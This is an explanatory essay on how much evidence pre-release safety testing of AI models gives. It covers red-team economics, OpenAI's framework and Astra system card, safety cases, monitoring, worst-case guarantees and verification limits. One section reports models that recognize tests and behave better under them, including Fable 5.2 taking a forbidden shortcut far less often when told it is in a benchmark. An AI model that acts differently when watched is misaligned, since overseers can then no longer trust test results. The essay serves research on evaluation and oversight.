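A good red team could supply it. Suppose each campaign costs $500,000, with q₁ at 90% and q₀ at 10%. Two independent clean campaigns cut the odds to about 1 in 8,000, which is low enough for release. The option of running both is worth about $7 million and costs $1 million. But if the second team overlooks every flaw the first one overlooked, two clean campaigns cut the odds only to about 1 in 800, and the developer should still hold the model back. So whether the teams overlook different flaws matters more than how many prompts they send.

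The values of P and L are guesses, especially for a harm that has never happened. The rule also leaves out the benefit of learning from a failure what to repair. Still, it identifies cases like the second example, where more testing of the same kind is pointless even if the guesses are quite far off.

### What OpenAI relied on in autumn 2026

OpenAI's standard for release leaves more room for judgement. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, the company does not deploy a model with a "High" level of dangerous capability until it has "sufficiently minimized" the risks. At the "Critical" level, the same requirement also applies during development. An internal advisory group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders accept or reject the recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees the decisions.

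OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on August 18, 2026, disclosed preliminary evidence that the company's upcoming model Astra might be at the Critical level for cybersecurity. OpenAI published the model's system card, a report on its testing and safeguards, 16 days later. According to eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra*, the final assessment placed Astra at the Critical level, based on benchmarks and expert-led testing. In one test, the model found unknown vulnerabilities and combined them into an attack that broke out of a browser's protections. A few successes like this are enough to prove that a model has a dangerous capability, but no similar demonstration can prove that its safeguards will always hold.

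OpenAI's claims about Astra's behaviour were largely comparisons with an earlier model. In a summary of its safety results, OpenAI reported that Astra responded more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol to difficult requests taken from real use and human red-teaming. Comparing two models takes more data than bounding the failure rate of one. Kaur calculated that a tester needs about 3,700 prompts per model for an 80% chance of detecting a drop in the failure rate from 1% to 0.5%. The largest of eight public test sets Kaur examined has 2,100. Developers can use fewer prompts if they choose requests on which models often fail, but the result then doesn't show how often the new model will fail in use.

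*EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) treats a system card as authoritative on the procedure a developer followed, but not as independent evidence that one model is safer than another. Readers often can't do the calculation themselves. In a preliminary review of nine documents from leading developers, Kaur found only one result that gave the exact numbers of harmful outcomes and trials.

Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI expanded its account of the limitations. The card now says that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings". It advises readers to consider that absence together with the remaining failures, the limits of monitoring and the evidence that models recognize tests.

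OpenAI also uses evidence other than fixed tests. Its *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists monitoring during training and use, adversarial auditing, and simulated deployment based on past conversations. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* argues that simulated deployment largely reduces the problem of coverage to simulating enough conversations and auditing the replies. Finding very rare harms would still require simulating too many conversations, so OpenAI presents simulation as a representative measure of risks above a certain frequency in current traffic, and targeted tests as the way to study rarer ones.

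*Safety cases* are meant to combine such evidence into a structured argument that a system is safe enough, as in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star", because new and complex behaviour emerges at each level of capability and makes the rigour of those industries hard to match. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out different protections for each stage of a model's development and use. Researchers first contain the model in isolated environments. When staff begin to use it, they test its alignment and monitor it closely. Before public release, they add protections against misuse and misalignment at scale.

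Containment and monitoring reduce L rather than P. In the example of the rare, severe harm, suppose a monitor prevents 99% of the damage. The loss from releasing a flawed model falls from $10 billion to $100 million, and the expected cost of release falls to $1 million, well below the cost of holding back. The developer could then release the model without testing its behaviour further. As with the reactor's separate safety system, the case for release now depends on evidence that the monitor works.

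### When a model recognizes the test

All these calculations assume that a flawed model fails in tests as often as it would in use. Suppose it recognizes 90% of test prompts as tests and behaves well on those. The expected number of failures falls by 90%, so 458 prompts provide about as much evidence as 46 that it doesn't recognize.

More prompts may not help if a model that recognizes one test recognizes them all. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a flawed model would recognize every test and pass it. A clean record is then at least 20% likely even if the model is flawed, so its likelihood ratio cannot fall below 0.2. The rare, severe harm required a ratio of about 0.1, which no number of such tests could provide.

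Some recent models behave differently when told about a test. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) put Claude models in an environment that tempts them to take a forbidden shortcut. Fable 5.2 took it in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The older Fable 5.1 hardly changed, going from 57% to 53%. At these rates, Fable 5.2 would get through ten runs without taking the shortcut about half the time with the extra line, and 2% of the time without it. The result comes from a few days' work on a single environment, and peralice calls it very tentative.

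Tests can also make models look less safe than they are in use. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, studied how six models act when they run into a warning, a restriction or an obstacle during long tasks. All six made the right decision less often in tests than in comparable situations in real use. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it the test's purpose changed the results substantially, and a correct description had the opposite effect to a wrong one. This may explain the change in Fable 5.2, since peralice's extra line also hinted at what the benchmark measured. This kind of bias is less dangerous, but it still makes a test a poor guide to how models behave in use.

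Developers can try to remove the effect. OpenAI reports that realistic context from past conversations seems to make models much less likely to notice a test. Developers can also interfere with the model's internal activity. *Igor Ivanov's Shortform* quotes an Anthropic system card on an experiment that suppressed one internal signal of being tested. Misaligned behaviour increased moderately, so the ordinary tests had made the model look somewhat better than it was. This method requires access to the model's internals, which outside testers often lack, and it works only on signals that researchers have found.

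### The dispute over worst-case targets

If tests can't rule out rare failures, developers could aim for systems that provably never fail badly. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued for this goal in 2018. A powerful AI system might quickly cause irreversible damage, so good average performance on the training data is not enough. The system must also avoid catastrophe in unfamiliar or very unlikely situations.

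Christiano wanted to prevent *malign* failures, in which a system applies its intelligence to something harmful, rather than ordinary mistakes. Developers might do this by training a second system to search for such failures, by formal verification, or by looking inside the model for signs of them. Christiano acknowledged that a search can always miss something. In his illustration, finding the Nth failure takes 2^N seconds, so a year of searching finds about 24 failures and a thousand years finds only ten more, while the world may contain many others.

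Critics doubt that anyone can reach this standard and know they have reached it. A search would have to find every kind of failure, verification needs a formal definition of harm that nobody has, and tools for looking inside a model may not reveal every problem in a form people understand. Proving a property for all inputs might also take far more computation than training the model, and the ratio of proof computation to training computation could grow as the model's environment becomes more complex.

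Another criticism is that worst-case targets are often the wrong ones. A plan that does as well as possible in the worst case may be unacceptable in every other case, like the railway timetable with enormous buffer times. Assuming the worst makes sense when a person or the system itself is looking for the system's weaknesses. If a failure is one of many possible results of training, its probability matters, and a developer who ignores that probability may spend years on far-fetched dangers.

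Defenders reply that the difficulty of a guarantee depends on the property. Some properties are easy to satisfy, in the sense that almost any useful model is similar to one that satisfies them. If learning the task takes nearly all of a model's capacity and the safety property takes very little, a guarantee might require little extra training. For example, an operating system can prevent an agent from changing files outside its own folder, whatever the agent tries, and most tasks don't require such changes. Robustness for image classifiers has turned out to be much harder to achieve. Nobody knows whether the difficulty of guaranteeing that a model never causes a catastrophe is closer to that of restricting file access or of making image classifiers robust. The answer may depend on how much developers can leave to simple barriers outside the model.

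### The verification trilemma

Agarwal argues that a full certificate of alignment is impossible in principle because of a trilemma. A verification method can have any two of these properties, but not all three: *soundness* (it never certifies a misaligned system), *completeness* (it certifies every aligned system), and *tractability* (it runs in polynomial time).

Part of the argument is solid. Checking properties of ReLU networks is NP-hard, so unless P = NP, no fast method can be both sound and complete for all of them. Rice's theorem shows that, for programs that can carry out any computation, no method always gives the right answer, however long it runs. Agarwal grants that the theorem does not apply to deployed language models, which have a fixed context length and limited numerical precision. The other part, the information barrier, applies only to a verifier that can't read the system's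 parameters.

Agarwal's experiment is weaker evidence for the predicted loss of completeness than Agarwal suggests. The aim was to prove that a network with 32 hidden units outputs at least 0.5 throughout a square region. Interval bounds proved this for up to 49% of the region but failed from 64% upwards. However, interval bounds are the crudest method available, and branching verifiers can settle questions about much larger networks. The network was also only 95% accurate on a grid of test points, so the property may be false somewhere in the region.

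The trilemma matters less to a developer who can choose what to build. Completeness requires a method to recognize every aligned system, including those written in a needlessly complicated way, but a developer needs only one good system that a sound and fast method accepts. Networks that cannot stretch distances are designed to meet that need, and their drawback is lost accuracy, which the trilemma does not address. Still, Agarwal sensibly advises that a safety claim should state which of the three properties it gives up, which inputs and which requirement the remaining guarantee covers, and what it does not cover.

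### Models that prove single answers

A user who needs one correct answer doesn't need a certificate for the whole model. *A Theory for Worst-Case vs. Average-Case Guarantees for LLMs* (Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2025) proposes *Self-Proving models*, which give an answer and then prove to a separate checking program that it is correct.

Suppose someone asks a model for the largest number that divides both 84 and 30. The model answers 6 and adds that 6 = 3 × 30 − 84. A checker confirms that 6 divides both numbers and that the equation holds. Any number that divides both 84 and 30 must also divide 3 × 30 − 84, so none can be larger than 6. No wrong answer could pass this check, and it requires no knowledge of the model.

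The proof can be an exchange in which the checker sends queries and the model replies. No model can get the checker to accept a wrong answer on any input. The guarantee that the model gives a correct answer with a valid proof is only typical, since it holds with high probability for inputs drawn from a stated distribution. Amit and colleagues analyse two ways to train such a model, which are learning from records of exchanges that the checker accepted and trial and error with the checker's decision as the reward.

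The approach avoids the trilemma because it doesn't certify the model. It works only where a program can check correctness, as in much of mathematics and in code with a formal specification. It can't certify that an answer is harmless, for the same reason that verifiers can't. Where it works, it also makes testing easier. A failure leaves the user without a proven answer rather than with a wrong one, so the developer mainly needs to know the average failure rate, which a stopping rule like Pilditch's is well suited to measuring.
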